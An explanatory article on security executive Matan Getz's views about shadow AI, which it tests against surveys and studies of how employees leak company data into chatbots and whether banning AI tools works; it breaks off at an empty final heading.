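# Matan Getz on shadow AI and company data leaking through generative AI tools

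## Who is Matan Getz, and what is shadow AI?

Matan Getz is an Israeli cybersecurity executive. He co-founded Aim Security, which sold software for controlling how businesses use AI. Cato Networks, which sells corporate networking and network security as a single cloud service, bought Aim in September 2025, and Getz has worked there since. He argues that employees already use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, and that company data leaks through those tools where security staff cannot see it. Because a company that banned AI would lose its benefits, he thinks companies should find out which AI tools their employees use and set rules for them.

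Getz has made this case publicly since January 2024. Over the same period, he has sold products that find shadow AI and enforce the rules on its use, first at Aim and now at Cato.

### Shadow AI

Suppose a sales manager has an hour to summarise a forty-page customer contract. The manager opens a personal ChatGPT account, pastes in the contract and asks for a one-page version. ChatGPT is generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text so that it can continue or respond to text. The prompt is whatever a user types, pastes or uploads with a request, so here it includes the whole contract, with its prices and names. Nobody in the company's IT or security departments knows that a copy of the contract has gone to another company's servers.

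Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without the knowledge or approval of their organisation's IT or security staff. In *What is shadow AI?*, an explainer for IBM, Krantz, Jonker and McGrath (2024) define it in much the same way and give the common example of an employee who uses ChatGPT to edit text or analyse data. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for applications that employees use at work without their IT department's approval. *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, in Communications of the ACM, introduces shadow AI by comparing it to shadow IT.

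Whether a tool counts as shadow AI depends on the company's permission, not the software. The same chatbot can be an approved tool under a company login and shadow AI under a personal one. An employee who asks a personal chatbot to polish a lunch invitation is also using shadow AI, so widespread use doesn't necessarily mean widespread harm. Communications of the ACM cited a finding from the security firm Prompt Security that organisations use 67 AI tools on average and that 90% of those tools lack official approval. This figure counts tools and doesn't measure how much sensitive material people put into them. Prompt Security was also a direct competitor of Aim and had the same reason to want the number to look big.

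Getz addresses his advice mainly to chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for protecting their organisations' data and systems. Most CISOs at large companies will already have some form of data loss prevention (DLP), software that inspects outgoing data and warns of or blocks transfers of sensitive material. Getz considers DLP a poor fit for chatbots.

He would have the CISO start with discovery, which means finding out who in the organisation uses which AI tools, and for what. In the example above, discovery would reveal the sales manager's personal account. Next come guardrails, which are rules that software enforces on what may go into or come out of an AI tool. A guardrail might remove customer names from a prompt before it leaves the company. An AI committee, a group inside the company that oversees the safety, legal and security sides of its AI use,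 would decide whether sales staff should give contracts to a chatbot at all. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as reading files or sending messages, as well as answering questions. A manager who would give a chatbot one contract might give an agent access to a whole mailbox.

### How much AI use there is to govern

The polling company Gallup regularly asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. Gallup's running page of indicators, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the results for August 2026. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the results for August 2025, from a survey of 23,068 people.

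| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

The top row includes people who have tried a chatbot only three times since January. The other two rows matter more for Getz's purposes, and they grew faster. The share of daily users rose by more than half in a year. Daily use also varies by industry: it is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks. Finance is especially relevant because banks and lenders hold a lot of other people's confidential data under strict rules, and Getz has named financial firms among Aim's customers from the start.

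Among AI users whom Gallup surveyed in 2026, 51% used AI for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, 39% for general assistance or problem-solving, and 16% each for coding and automation. Frequent users also report spending less time searching and writing since they took up AI, according to Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Writing and editing, the most common use, tends to put work material into prompts because a chatbot can't edit a document without being given it. These figures don't show whether that material was a confidential contract or a newsletter.

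These usage figures don't measure shadow AI directly, because they cover every kind of AI use, including plenty that employers support. For instance, 49% of employees told Gallup that their organisation has integrated AI to improve how it works. Subtracting that 49% from the 53% who use AI wouldn't give the share using shadow AI, since an employee at a company with an official AI tool may still prefer a personal account. The 53% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of US employees who could be using AI without their employer's knowledge. The true share could be slightly higher, because people who hide their AI use from an employer may not be candid with a pollster.

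Only 26% of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work. An adoption plan differs from a rule about which tools staff may use, but where management has said little about AI, much of the "unapproved" use probably involves people who never knew they needed approval.

### From Unit 8200 to Cato

Before Aim, Getz worked on both protecting data and making it more widely available. In written answers to FinSMEs, a site that covers startup funding, he said he had been deputy CISO of the Israeli military. He had also been a chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of information systems, in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, where he led a research and development division of 150 engineers. In *Introducing Aim*, Getz (2024) wrote that his goal as CIO was "to make data accessible to all employees and stakeholders".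 He told FinSMEs that he had worked there for the "secure and safe adoption of AI and big data", which he said foreshadowed his later career. His work at Aim does look like a continuation of that effort. By his own account, he favored wider access well before ChatGPT, and in the launch post he called it "unbearable" to think that fear or misunderstanding might hold generative AI back.

These details come from Getz, or from biographies that closely resemble his own. Dark Reading's *Matan Getz*, his author page on that security news site, lists the same posts and the same figure of 150 engineers. In the seed-round interview, Getz said he had built the military's largest defensive AI project in data science, but a few months later he told FinSMEs (2024) that his and his co-founder's experience included developing "one of the largest" such projects for Unit 8200. The project's ranking is therefore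 unreliable, though the posts he held are relevant to his views.

Getz founded Aim with Adir Gruss, also a veteran of Unit 8200, who became its chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Aim Security raises $18M to bolster generative AI security* (2024) and Lennon, in *Cato Networks Acquires AI Security Firm Aim Security*, both date Aim's founding to 2022, but Getz told FinSMEs it was 2023. Yet in *Aim Security is joining Cato Networks!*, Getz (2025) recalled that the first software engineers arrived in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perhaps the work began before the company formally existed.

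Aim soon announced a $10 million seed round led by the venture capital firm YL Ventures, on January 31, 2024, and an $18 million Series A round led by Canaan Partners, on June 17. On September 3, 2025, Cato announced that it had bought Aim, in what Cato Networks (2025) called its first acquisition. The Israeli technology news site CTech put the price at $350 million, and its page of stories on the company, *Aim Security*, gives the dates of all three deals. A month before the Cato deal, CTech had reported that the security company SentinelOne was paying $250 million for Prompt Security, the source of the 67-tools figure. It described that summer as one in which young companies "with modest revenues drew nine-figure deals". Buyers evidently believed that companies would pay to control their employees' AI use, but the deals are not evidence that the leaks are as bad as the sellers maintain.

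In his post on the sale, Getz wrote that he would lead AI security at Cato and report to Shlomo Kramer, its chief executive. By March 2026 he was vice president of AI security, and Cato Networks (2026) quoted him when it launched Cato AI Security, a product built on what it had acquired with Aim. Cato lists "governing employee use of AI tools" as the product's first use. Aim's product had done this from the beginning, and its features closely matched the problems Getz described. In Aim's launch post, he wrote that customers could see in real time which generative AI applications their employees used and get an alert when somebody entered sensitive data into an LLM.

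### What Getz has said in public

Getz has a thin public record for somebody in his position. His longer pieces are one commentary for Dark Reading, a few posts on Aim's blog and the two written interviews with FinSMEs. The rest is quotations of a sentence or two in news stories and press releases.

Getz's one known talk is a panel at the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity meeting in Geneva in November 2024. The only source for what he said there is his own write-up, Aim Security's *Reflections from the WEF Annual Meeting on Cybersecurity 2024*. The panel was about AI agents, so it only partly concerns employees' use of chatbots. He advised security leaders to write clear policies on the approved use of agents, identify the sensitive data that agents can reach and put guardrails around it. Elsewhere in the write-up, he noted the rise of AI committees and called the choice between fully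 blocking and fully allowing AI applications outdated. He also recalled that the hundreds of security leaders in the room stressed the rewards of AI over the risks. His account may well be accurate, but it comes from someone with a product to sell, who described himself as the only "emerging security vendor" there.

The interviews also need careful reading, because each accompanied a funding announcement and the answers read like prepared text, as some probably were. In June 2024 Getz told FinSMEs that security leaders were "caught in a perpetual cycle of 'playing catchup'" with AI, and that they ended up either blocking it completely or leaving the company at risk. SiliconANGLE attributed the same phrase and the same two outcomes to Aim. Both outlets most likely used the same press release, so the two appearances count as one statement, which Getz put his name to but may not have written.

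Getz also offers very little data. In the first interview he cited a 2023 McKinsey survey in which a third of respondents reported regular use of generative AI in at least one business function. Like Gallup's figures, this measures adoption. The closest he came to evidence on leaks was a testimonial from the CISO of Cerebral, a health technology company and Aim customer, who told FinSMEs that Aim had helped verify that sensitive data was not leaking to public AI tools. This could mean that the product worked or that the feared leak wasn't there. Either way, it comes from one customer, in an interview about the vendor's own funding.

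Readers can easily credit Getz with things that other people said. An episode of *The Professional CISO* about Aim features Dan Anderson, and Cato Networks quotes Etay Maor on its shadow AI survey. The phrase "shadow AI" also calls for some caution. Cato used it in the acquisition announcement, in marketing copy about what Aim's software discovers. Getz didn't use it in the launch post, either FinSMEs interview, the Geneva write-up or his post on the sale. In those sources, he wrote about which AI applications employees use and what they put into them.

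## How does Getz say company data escapes, and is he right?

In 2023, Samsung employees put internal source code and confidential meeting notes into ChatGPT, and Samsung then blocked the tool. Kimbel, Glas and Pernul use the case in *Security and Privacy Perspectives on Using ChatGPT at the Workplace* to illustrate how people disclose confidential data while trying to get their work done. Samsung lost control of the code without being hacked, when its own staff pasted it into ChatGPT. Kimbel and colleagues don't mention anyone outside OpenAI obtaining it afterwards.

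The Samsung incident was therefore a case of exposure, meaning that data reached a place its owner doesn't control. Harm would be a further step, such as a rival using the code. People often conflate the two when they discuss shadow AI, but the evidence for exposure is much stronger than the evidence for harm. Most of what Getz says about escaping data also concerns exposure, although his point about training goes further.

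### Can a prompt resurface in someone else's chat?

When Aim launched publicly at the end of January 2024, Getz said organisations feared that data in a prompt might one day train an AI model, which would then make the data accessible to anyone. This is a journalist's paraphrase, from Security Boulevard's *Aim Security to Limit Exposure of Sensitive Data to Generative AI Services*. Getz didn't claim there that it had happened.

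Company data leaks this way only if the provider stores the prompt and trains a model on it, and the model then reproduces the data for a stranger. The provider almost certainly stores the prompt. Whether it trains on the prompt depends on the type of account, under the current terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the chatbot Claude).

| Account | May the provider train on prompts? | How long does it keep them? |
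|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Until the user deletes them; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training |
| Claude, commercial | Not by default | 30 days for the most capable ("Mythos-class") models |

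Even after opting out, a ChatGPT user who clicks "thumbs up" on an answer may hand over the whole conversation for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule for feedback. It also lets the company use conversations it flags for safety review, including to train the models its safety team uses.

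Employees often use AI at work under consumer terms. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 47% of enterprise AI conversations took place on personal accounts. Of the conversations under a corporate email address, another 14% ran on personal subscriptions, which would bring the total to about 55%. Akamai, a security company, also says the data in those subscriptions was going into public model training. That claim is too definite, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let users refuse to have their data used for training. Some of the conversations on personal accounts were also presumably unrelated to work.

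The weakest part of Getz's account is the step where the model reproduces the data. Kimbel and colleagues cite an attack by Nasr and others, who used special prompts to make ChatGPT output pieces of its training data, some of it confidential. But a rival could get the sales manager's contract this way only if the model had memorised that document and the rival knew how to extract it. OpenAI also tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, although this wouldn't necessarily remove a trade secret.

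Getz's argument would be stronger if he left out training. A stored prompt can leak even if no model is trained on it. Kimbel and colleagues also describe a 2023 bug that showed some ChatGPT users the chat titles, names and banking details of others. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read consumer chats for certain purposes, such as investigating abuse, and asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". A business account solves most of the training problem, but the provider still stores the company's text on its servers.

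### What does older DLP software miss?

In the same Security Boulevard article, Getz argued that existing DLP tools could not identify sensitive data in prompts. Their methods suggest why this might be so. Akamai says older DLP usually relies on exact matching, fingerprints, regular expressions, dictionaries and predefined classifications. A regular expression is a template for text, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. A dictionary is a list of words to watch for, such as the code names of secret projects. A fingerprint is a signature that the software computes from a known document to recognise copies.

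An employee might type, "Make this sound less alarming. On Monday we tell the Leeds office that Harrow is buying us, and that payroll moves to their team in June." If the merger is still secret, this prompt is extremely sensitive, but it contains no card number or ID number for the templates to match. A dictionary would catch it only if someone had listed "Harrow", and if the two firms already do business, it would then also flag every routine message about Harrow. A fingerprint of the board's merger paper would catch a pasted copy, but probably not an employee's own summary.

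Classification by meaning instead uses a language model, or a smaller model trained on examples, to estimate whether a prompt describes something like an acquisition, whatever words it uses. Aim used LLMs in roughly this way. Such filters make mistakes. They also can't determine from the prompt whether a merger is still secret, and the same sentence would be harmless once the merger was public.

Getz is right about the mechanism, then, but his claim that existing DLP could not find sensitive data in prompts is too broad, at least as the journalist paraphrased it. Pattern matching is good at finding a customer's card number in a prompt. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI's Impact* (2025) reported that the average monthly number of data security incidents tied to generative AI had risen 2.5 times, to 14% of all such incidents in traffic to online business applications. Palo Alto Networks, which sells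 security software, counts these as DLP incidents, so some DLP evidently catches something. The count leaves out what DLP missed, and we would need that number to judge Getz's claim properly.

Some practitioners also still recommend DLP. David Kuo, an executive director at Wells Fargo, told Communications of the ACM that organisations should have it in place as part of their response to shadow AI.

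People also use the term DLP somewhat inconsistently. Security Boulevard presented Aim's own platform in 2024 as providing DLP capabilities. By September 2025, Getz was writing about people who had responded to ChatGPT "with outdated tools like DLP". These descriptions are compatible if he meant the older, pattern-matching kind. But other vendors have kept the label for newer software. LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai has since bought, sells "GenAI DLP", and Akamai recommends "AI-specific DLP" that takes account of context. A CISO who hears that DLP is outdated should ask which product the speaker means, and whether it can inspect text that someone pastes into a personal account.

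### Can an assistant show employees the wrong files?

At Aim's launch, SecurityWeek quoted Getz as warning that some AI tools connect to a company's systems and may "flatten the authorization layer", meaning the rules for which employees can open which files.

The phrase may not be his. Help Net Security's *Aim Security raises $10 million to unlock the full potential of GenAI* includes the same sentence as part of the announcement, without attributing it to anyone. There the sentence is about copilots, the AI assistants that companies themselves adopt, whereas SecurityWeek put it straight after a passage on shadow AI. Help Net Security's version makes more sense, because an assistant usually gets broad access to company files from someone in IT, which makes this largely a risk of approved AI.

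Here is how it could happen. Suppose that a company keeps its redundancy plans in a spreadsheet that only the HR department can open.

1. The IT department connects an assistant to the company's files through a single account that can open everything, including HR's folder.
2. The assistant's software copies the text of all the files into a search index.
3. A salesperson asks the assistant whether any changes are coming to the sales team.
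4. The software searches the index, finds the spreadsheet and adds the matching rows to the prompt that it sends to the LLM.
5. The LLM answers with the names of the people who will lose their jobs.

The salesperson never opened the spreadsheet, and the software didn't check whether they were allowed to. A sensible designer would add that check to the search in step 4. Google says its Gemini assistant for office software works this way, reaching only content that the user already has permission to open.

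Files with the wrong permissions are still a problem. If someone in HR once shared the spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, Gemini could find it for the salesperson without breaking any rule. The permissions were already wrong, so the assistant hasn't flattened them, but it has made the mistake much easier to find, and the harm to the people on the list is much the same.

Weak access rules around AI seem to be common, at least among companies that have had a breach. IBM studies such companies every year, and in its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40% of them reported using access controls on AI models and data. Among those that had an attack on an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper controls. These figures make Getz's "may" look reasonable, but they don't measure how often an assistant has shown an employee the wrong file, which is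 what he was warning about.

Giving an AI tool access to a file also doesn't mean the file will be used for training. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from consumer training data, unless someone copies it into the conversation.

### When does pasting personal data break the law?

Getz has said little about the law. SecurityWeek quoted him mentioning "GenAI regulation issues" in connection with companies building AI into their own applications. The prediction in Security Boulevard that fines were only a matter of time seems to be the journalist's, not his.

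The legal worry is still serious. Under Articles 5, 6 and 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must have a legal basis for using personal data, limit its use to compatible purposes, and have a contract with any outside firm that processes the data on its behalf. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint, with name and address, into a personal chatbot account to draft a reply, the employer has no contract with the chatbot's provider that covers that account, and may never have told the customer that such a firm would receive the complaint. The company could be in breach as soon as the employee pastes the text, even if nobody at the provider ever looks at it.

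Kimbel and colleagues cite reports that staff at several Australian hospitals put patient data into ChatGPT to write medical reports, without the patients' consent.

Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) reports that 21% of security incidents involving shadow AI in IBM's 2026 study led to a regulatory fine. This figure doesn't measure the chance that an employee's prompt will lead to a fine. It comes from companies' own reports, not a count of regulators' decisions. A regulator might also have fined a company for poor security in general, or for telling its customers too late, in an incident where shadow AI played some part.

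### How often do employees paste sensitive data?

The most widely circulated number, 77%, comes from LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025), which draws on software that LayerX's customers install in their employees' browsers. The software records what employees do rather than what they admit to, which is a real strength. But LayerX sells products meant to address the problem, its customers aren't a random sample of companies, and the report gives no sample size.

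LayerX reports that 45% of employees use AI and that 77% of employees paste data into generative AI tools. The 77% must be a share of AI users, since employees who don't use AI can't paste data into it. That means about 35 out of 100 employees paste something into an AI tool. LayerX adds that 22% of those who paste include personal or payment card data, or roughly 8 employees in 100.

Even this may be too high. Underhill (2025), in *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*, describes the same research but reports that about 18% of employees paste data and that 77% is ChatGPT's share of chatbot access. These figures contradict Underhill's own headline and would reduce the 8 employees to about 4. Tom's Guide's *Employees are unknowingly leaking company secrets through ChatGPT, new report warns* gives 77% as the share of interactions that involve real company data. The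 AI-generated summary in OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* says 77% of employees paste *sensitive* data and classifies the harm as "realized and ongoing", although LayerX measured pasting and did not show that it harmed anyone.

Four to eight employees in 100 is still 400 to 800 people at a bank with 10,000 staff. The estimate leaves out secrets other than personal or card data, such as those in the merger prompt, so the share of employees who paste something sensitive could be well above 8 in 100.

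Newer figures are based on conversations instead of people. In LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), a little over 6% of enterprise AI conversations contained sensitive data. Akamai, working from LayerX's data, gives an average of 36 conversations per user, so the average user would have had about two such conversations. A small group of heavy users pulls that average up, and most people probably had fewer. Cyberhaven, another vendor, reports in *The 2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) that data transfers into AI tools rose 80% in a year, even though the share of employees using these tools has stalled at about 38%.

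Surveys produce higher numbers. Communications of the ACM cites one by Telus Digital in which 57% of respondents admitted to entering sensitive information into public AI assistants. The number could be higher because the survey asked whether people had ever done it, or because respondents counted more than card numbers and addresses as "sensitive."

Between September and November 2023, Kimbel and colleagues at the University of Regensburg, who have nothing to sell, interviewed 17 people in Germany who used ChatGPT at work. Only two reported any guidelines from their employer, but the participants generally knew that OpenAI might use their data. They tried to keep sensitive material out of their prompts or anonymise it, with occasional lapses. A sample of 17 volunteers, partly from the researchers' own networks, can't show how common this caution is, and people tend to describe themselves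 as careful. Still, the interviews make headlines about reckless staff look less convincing.

Knowing the risks doesn't always prevent leaks. Akamai recounts press reports from early 2026 that an official put internal documents from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects government networks, into a public AI tool. The documents weren't classified, but they weren't meant for outsiders.

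### Does exposure lead to breaches?

IBM's study comes closest to measuring harm. IBM sponsored it, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried it out. The study covered 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). IBM sells data security software, so it too has an interest in the result.

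Incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) to 43% in the 2026 edition. It isn't clear what the 43% is a share of. Kiteworks, also a vendor, gives it as a share of breached organisations, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) gives it as a share of security incidents. Either way, every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the figure doesn't show that 43% of all companies have had a shadow AI incident. The rise is also hard to interpret because the 2025 edition was the first to look at shadow AI, so there are only two years to compare. Part of the rise may come from companies getting better at noticing these incidents.

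Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 49% of incidents involving shadow AI ended in data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations and 35% damaged the organisation's reputation. These figures support Getz's argument, but "involving shadow AI" covers more than an employee pasting a contract into ChatGPT. It could also include an attacker breaking into an unapproved AI tool, in which case the employee's prompt did not cause the breach.

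The cost figures have a similar weakness. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), from the US law firm Baker Donelson, gives an average of $5.39 million for incidents involving shadow AI, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Shadow AI might have caused the extra $400,000, but the difference might equally arise because companies that don't know what AI their staff use are often bad at other parts of security too, and take longer to find any breach.

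## Why does Getz oppose banning AI tools, and does the evidence agree?

The obvious way to keep contracts and source code out of chatbots is to block the chatbots. Samsung did this in 2023, and it had company. In a 2024 Cisco survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals, which Tech Monitor covered, more than a quarter of companies had banned generative AI. Getz thinks such bans are a mistake. His argument, pieced together from several short texts, goes roughly like this:

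1. Employees will use AI at work whether or not their company wants them to.
2. A company that bans AI gives up the productivity that AI would bring.
3. A ban is hard to enforce, and it pushes AI use out of the security team's sight.
4. So the security team should make AI use safe instead of forbidding it.

Getz never sets out the argument against bans this way, and part of it isn't his. In his first interview with FinSMEs, he called the adoption of generative AI "unstoppable" and said companies had to choose between compromising security and obstructing productivity. He repeated the productivity point in the second FinSMEs interview. But the claim that bans "may be impossible to enforce" comes from Mike Vizard, the journalist who wrote the Security Boulevard article. Vizard credits Getz only with the point in the next sentence, that organisations need policies that let people use these services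 safely.

Getz may well agree with Vizard about enforcement, and his colleague Asaf Shoshani did. Shoshani (2024) wrote in *Mastering AI application Whac-a-Mole*, a post on Aim's blog, that blocking every known AI app is no long-term solution because "employees will find ways around it".

Even "unstoppable" isn't entirely clear. Getz went on to say that security leaders must deal with AI's adoption "or their business will be left behind", which is about competition between companies and doesn't imply that any particular employee will defy a ban.

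Getz's claims that employees ignore bans and that bans reduce productivity are also in tension, because a ban reduces productivity only to the extent that employees obey it. The argument works best if careful employees obey and lose a useful tool while others keep using it in secret. How bad a ban is then depends on how many employees are in each group.

### Is Getz against limits altogether?

In the launch post, Getz wrote that AI's power "cannot - and should not - be harnessed, not even for security's sake". He presumably meant "held back", since "harnessed" usually means "put to use". But Aim's product existed partly to hold AI back. In a January 2024 article, Vizard paraphrased Getz as saying that the goal was to let security teams limit what types of data people share with AI. In his November 2024 Geneva write-up for Aim Security, Getz also asked for guardrails and rejected only the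 "outdated binary approach" of all or nothing.

Getz doesn't seem to have changed his mind between these texts. One copy of the launch post is dated April 2024 and another October 2024, and he supported limits both before and after. He probably opposes limits on whether employees can use AI but supports limits on what they put into it, in which case the line in the launch post is a slogan that overstates his view.

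### Do employees ignore bans?

Some employees use AI tools despite a company ban. Katie Smith worked in data analytics at a retail chain that blocked all generative AI websites. In SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025), she says she used a personal ChatGPT account to help write work emails. She later moved to a consulting firm that gives its staff AI tools.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes eight participants whose companies disallowed generative AI, and some admitted using it secretly. They had stronger reasons than most to use it. One described being unable to press "a bunch of buttons" to get back to a chat message while a whole meeting waited. A ban also depends on people who oversee others' work to enforce it, but another participant, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned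 a blind eye" to AI use when it seemed to improve the work.

The best-known figure comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), which surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspect or have evidence that employees are using prohibited public AI tools. This supports the claim that employees get around bans, but Gartner combines organisations that only suspect this with those that have evidence of it. The figure also counts an organisation the same way however many employees break the rule. And it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether prohibiting the tools increased their use, reduced it or made no difference.

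Cato Networks' *Shadow AI Governance Lags as AI Adoption Soars* (2025), a survey by Getz's own employer, has the same limitation. Of the more than 600 IT leaders surveyed, 61% had found unauthorised AI tools in their organisations, but those tools were not necessarily banned.

Software AG, a German software company, asked 6,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and Germany about bans, but two accounts of the results differ. Software AG's *Shadow AI White Paper* (2024) reports that 75% of knowledge workers use AI, more than half of those users use personal tools, and half of that group would continue despite a ban. That comes to about 19% of all knowledge workers. UNLEASH's *Half of workers use unauthorized AI at work* (2024) reports that 46% of all knowledge workers wouldn't give the tools up, more than twice as many.

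Either way, these are answers to a hypothetical question. It is easier to tell a pollster that you would defy your employer than to do it after a colleague gets a warning. In the white paper's version, half of the people using personal tools did not say they would continue. If they stopped, the ban would halve this kind of shadow AI, which many CISOs would consider a success.

People give mundane reasons for using AI. UNLEASH lists saving time (83%), making the job easier (81%) and being more productive (71%). Eran Toch, a Tel Aviv University professor who studies privacy, says in CTech's *Inside the struggle to control employees' AI use* that competitive pressure gives employees an incentive to get around their employer's restrictions. That seems right, but employees have the same incentive to use AI without restrictions. Restrictions make it harder to use, and may give employees who ignore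 them an advantage over colleagues who comply.

### The MIT figures aren't about bans

People who argue against bans often cite *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA. As VentureBeat quotes it, only 40% of companies had bought an official LLM subscription, while workers from over 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for work. Fortune (2025) called this a booming "shadow AI economy". DNV, a company that advises on risk, goes further in *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, concluding from the same figures that bans have not stopped adoption, "only driven it out of sight".

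That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company without a subscription hasn't necessarily banned anything. It may have no policy, or a manager who lets staff use whatever they like. The 90% is also a share of companies, not workers, so a company with a handful of regular users could count. The evidence was fairly limited too. IDM's *Shadow AI Economy Bypasses IT Governance* reports that the researchers analysed over 300 public AI initiatives and interviewed people from 52 organisations. The figures do show that demand for AI far exceeded what companies had bought, which supports Getz's first premise but not the claim about bans.

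MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* also argues that banning won't work. It draws on research with more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organisations, so it is good evidence of what executives believe. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the risk almost unchanged. Such a model depends on its builders' assumption about how many employees will evade the ban, which is what we want to find out.

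### Does an employer's policy change how much people use AI?

The best evidence here comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, law and software development. They compared workers in the same occupation with similar characteristics.

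| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encourages use only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The top row supports Getz because two in five workers had tried chatbots without encouragement from their employer. But the differences between the rows suggest that an employer's attitude greatly affects use, although some of the gap may exist because workers who are keen on chatbots end up at employers who are too. If encouragement raises use this much, a ban would probably reduce it at least somewhat.

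The table doesn't measure that effect, because the top row isn't a group of employers with bans. Only about 6% of employers in the survey prohibited chatbots. An earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers by the same economists does provide some direct evidence that some people obey restrictions. Their paper *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) reports that employer restrictions often hindered workers who saw potential in ChatGPT. Chicago Booth's account of the research adds that men were more likely than women to say they avoided ChatGPT because of such restrictions or worries about confidentiality.

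### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT?

A study could settle the matter by measuring employees' AI use before and after their company banned it and comparing them with employees elsewhere, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide over privacy concerns for about a month, starting on April 1, 2023.

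Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of releasing software on a given day was about 2.4%, but for the Italians it fell by roughly half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user connects from, jumped in Italy. Use of Tor bridges, another way around blocks, rose by about 9%. They conclude that Italians lost a couple of days working out how to get around the ban and then carried on.

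This is the strongest evidence that people evade bans, but it has gaps. The dip didn't show up in broader measures of coding activity, or among developers with no listed organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025), which estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in developers' productivity, points out that the rise in VPN searches covers all Italian internet users. Some of them may have wanted ChatGPT for homework rather than coding. As *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes, Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot remained available, so some developers may have switched, as some employees probably would if their company blocked only ChatGPT.

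A company's ban might work better or worse than Italy's. An employer can control the laptop and discipline the person using it, which a data protection authority can't do to an individual programmer. But the employer can't control the employee's phone.

### What does a ban cost?

Evidence from Italy also offers some support for the productivity premise. WashU (2023), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that shares in the most exposed Italian industries returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks during the ban. This gap reflects investors' fears, which may have included further Italian regulation.

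The Danish results support Getz less. Where employers did everything to promote chatbots, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on chatbot users' earnings or hours in official records up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects above 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't grown or shrunk relative to others either. Earnings don't measure output, since a worker can get more done for the same pay. Still, two years after ChatGPT's release, there was little sign that companies that held back were being "left behind". AI tools have become far more capable since then, so a ban probably does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2024.

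### Out of whose sight?

Bans can hide AI use only if the company could see it before. A company with no ban and no monitoring can't see what employees do on personal accounts either. People also hide AI use for reasons other than bans. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. A company can also enforce a ban and monitor employees at the same time, since a web filter that blocks ChatGPT can record who tried to open it.

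A stronger form of this worry is that a ban pushes people to riskier services. The security company Kaspersky warns in its guide to blocking, *Taming shadow-AI on corporate devices*, that an outright ban leaves users "hunting for sketchy third-party sites" that connect to the same chatbot. An unknown operator would then receive the employer's text, as would OpenAI. Kaspersky advises offering an approved alternative before blocking anything.

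A block can be worthwhile even if some employees get around it. They can also photograph a screen and send the picture to a chatbot from home, as Toch points out, but photographing a forty-page contract is tedious, so most people in a hurry won't bother. Cloudflare, which promotes DLP as an alternative to bans, concedes that a ban "may help curtail usage and associated data leakage".

### When does blocking make sense?

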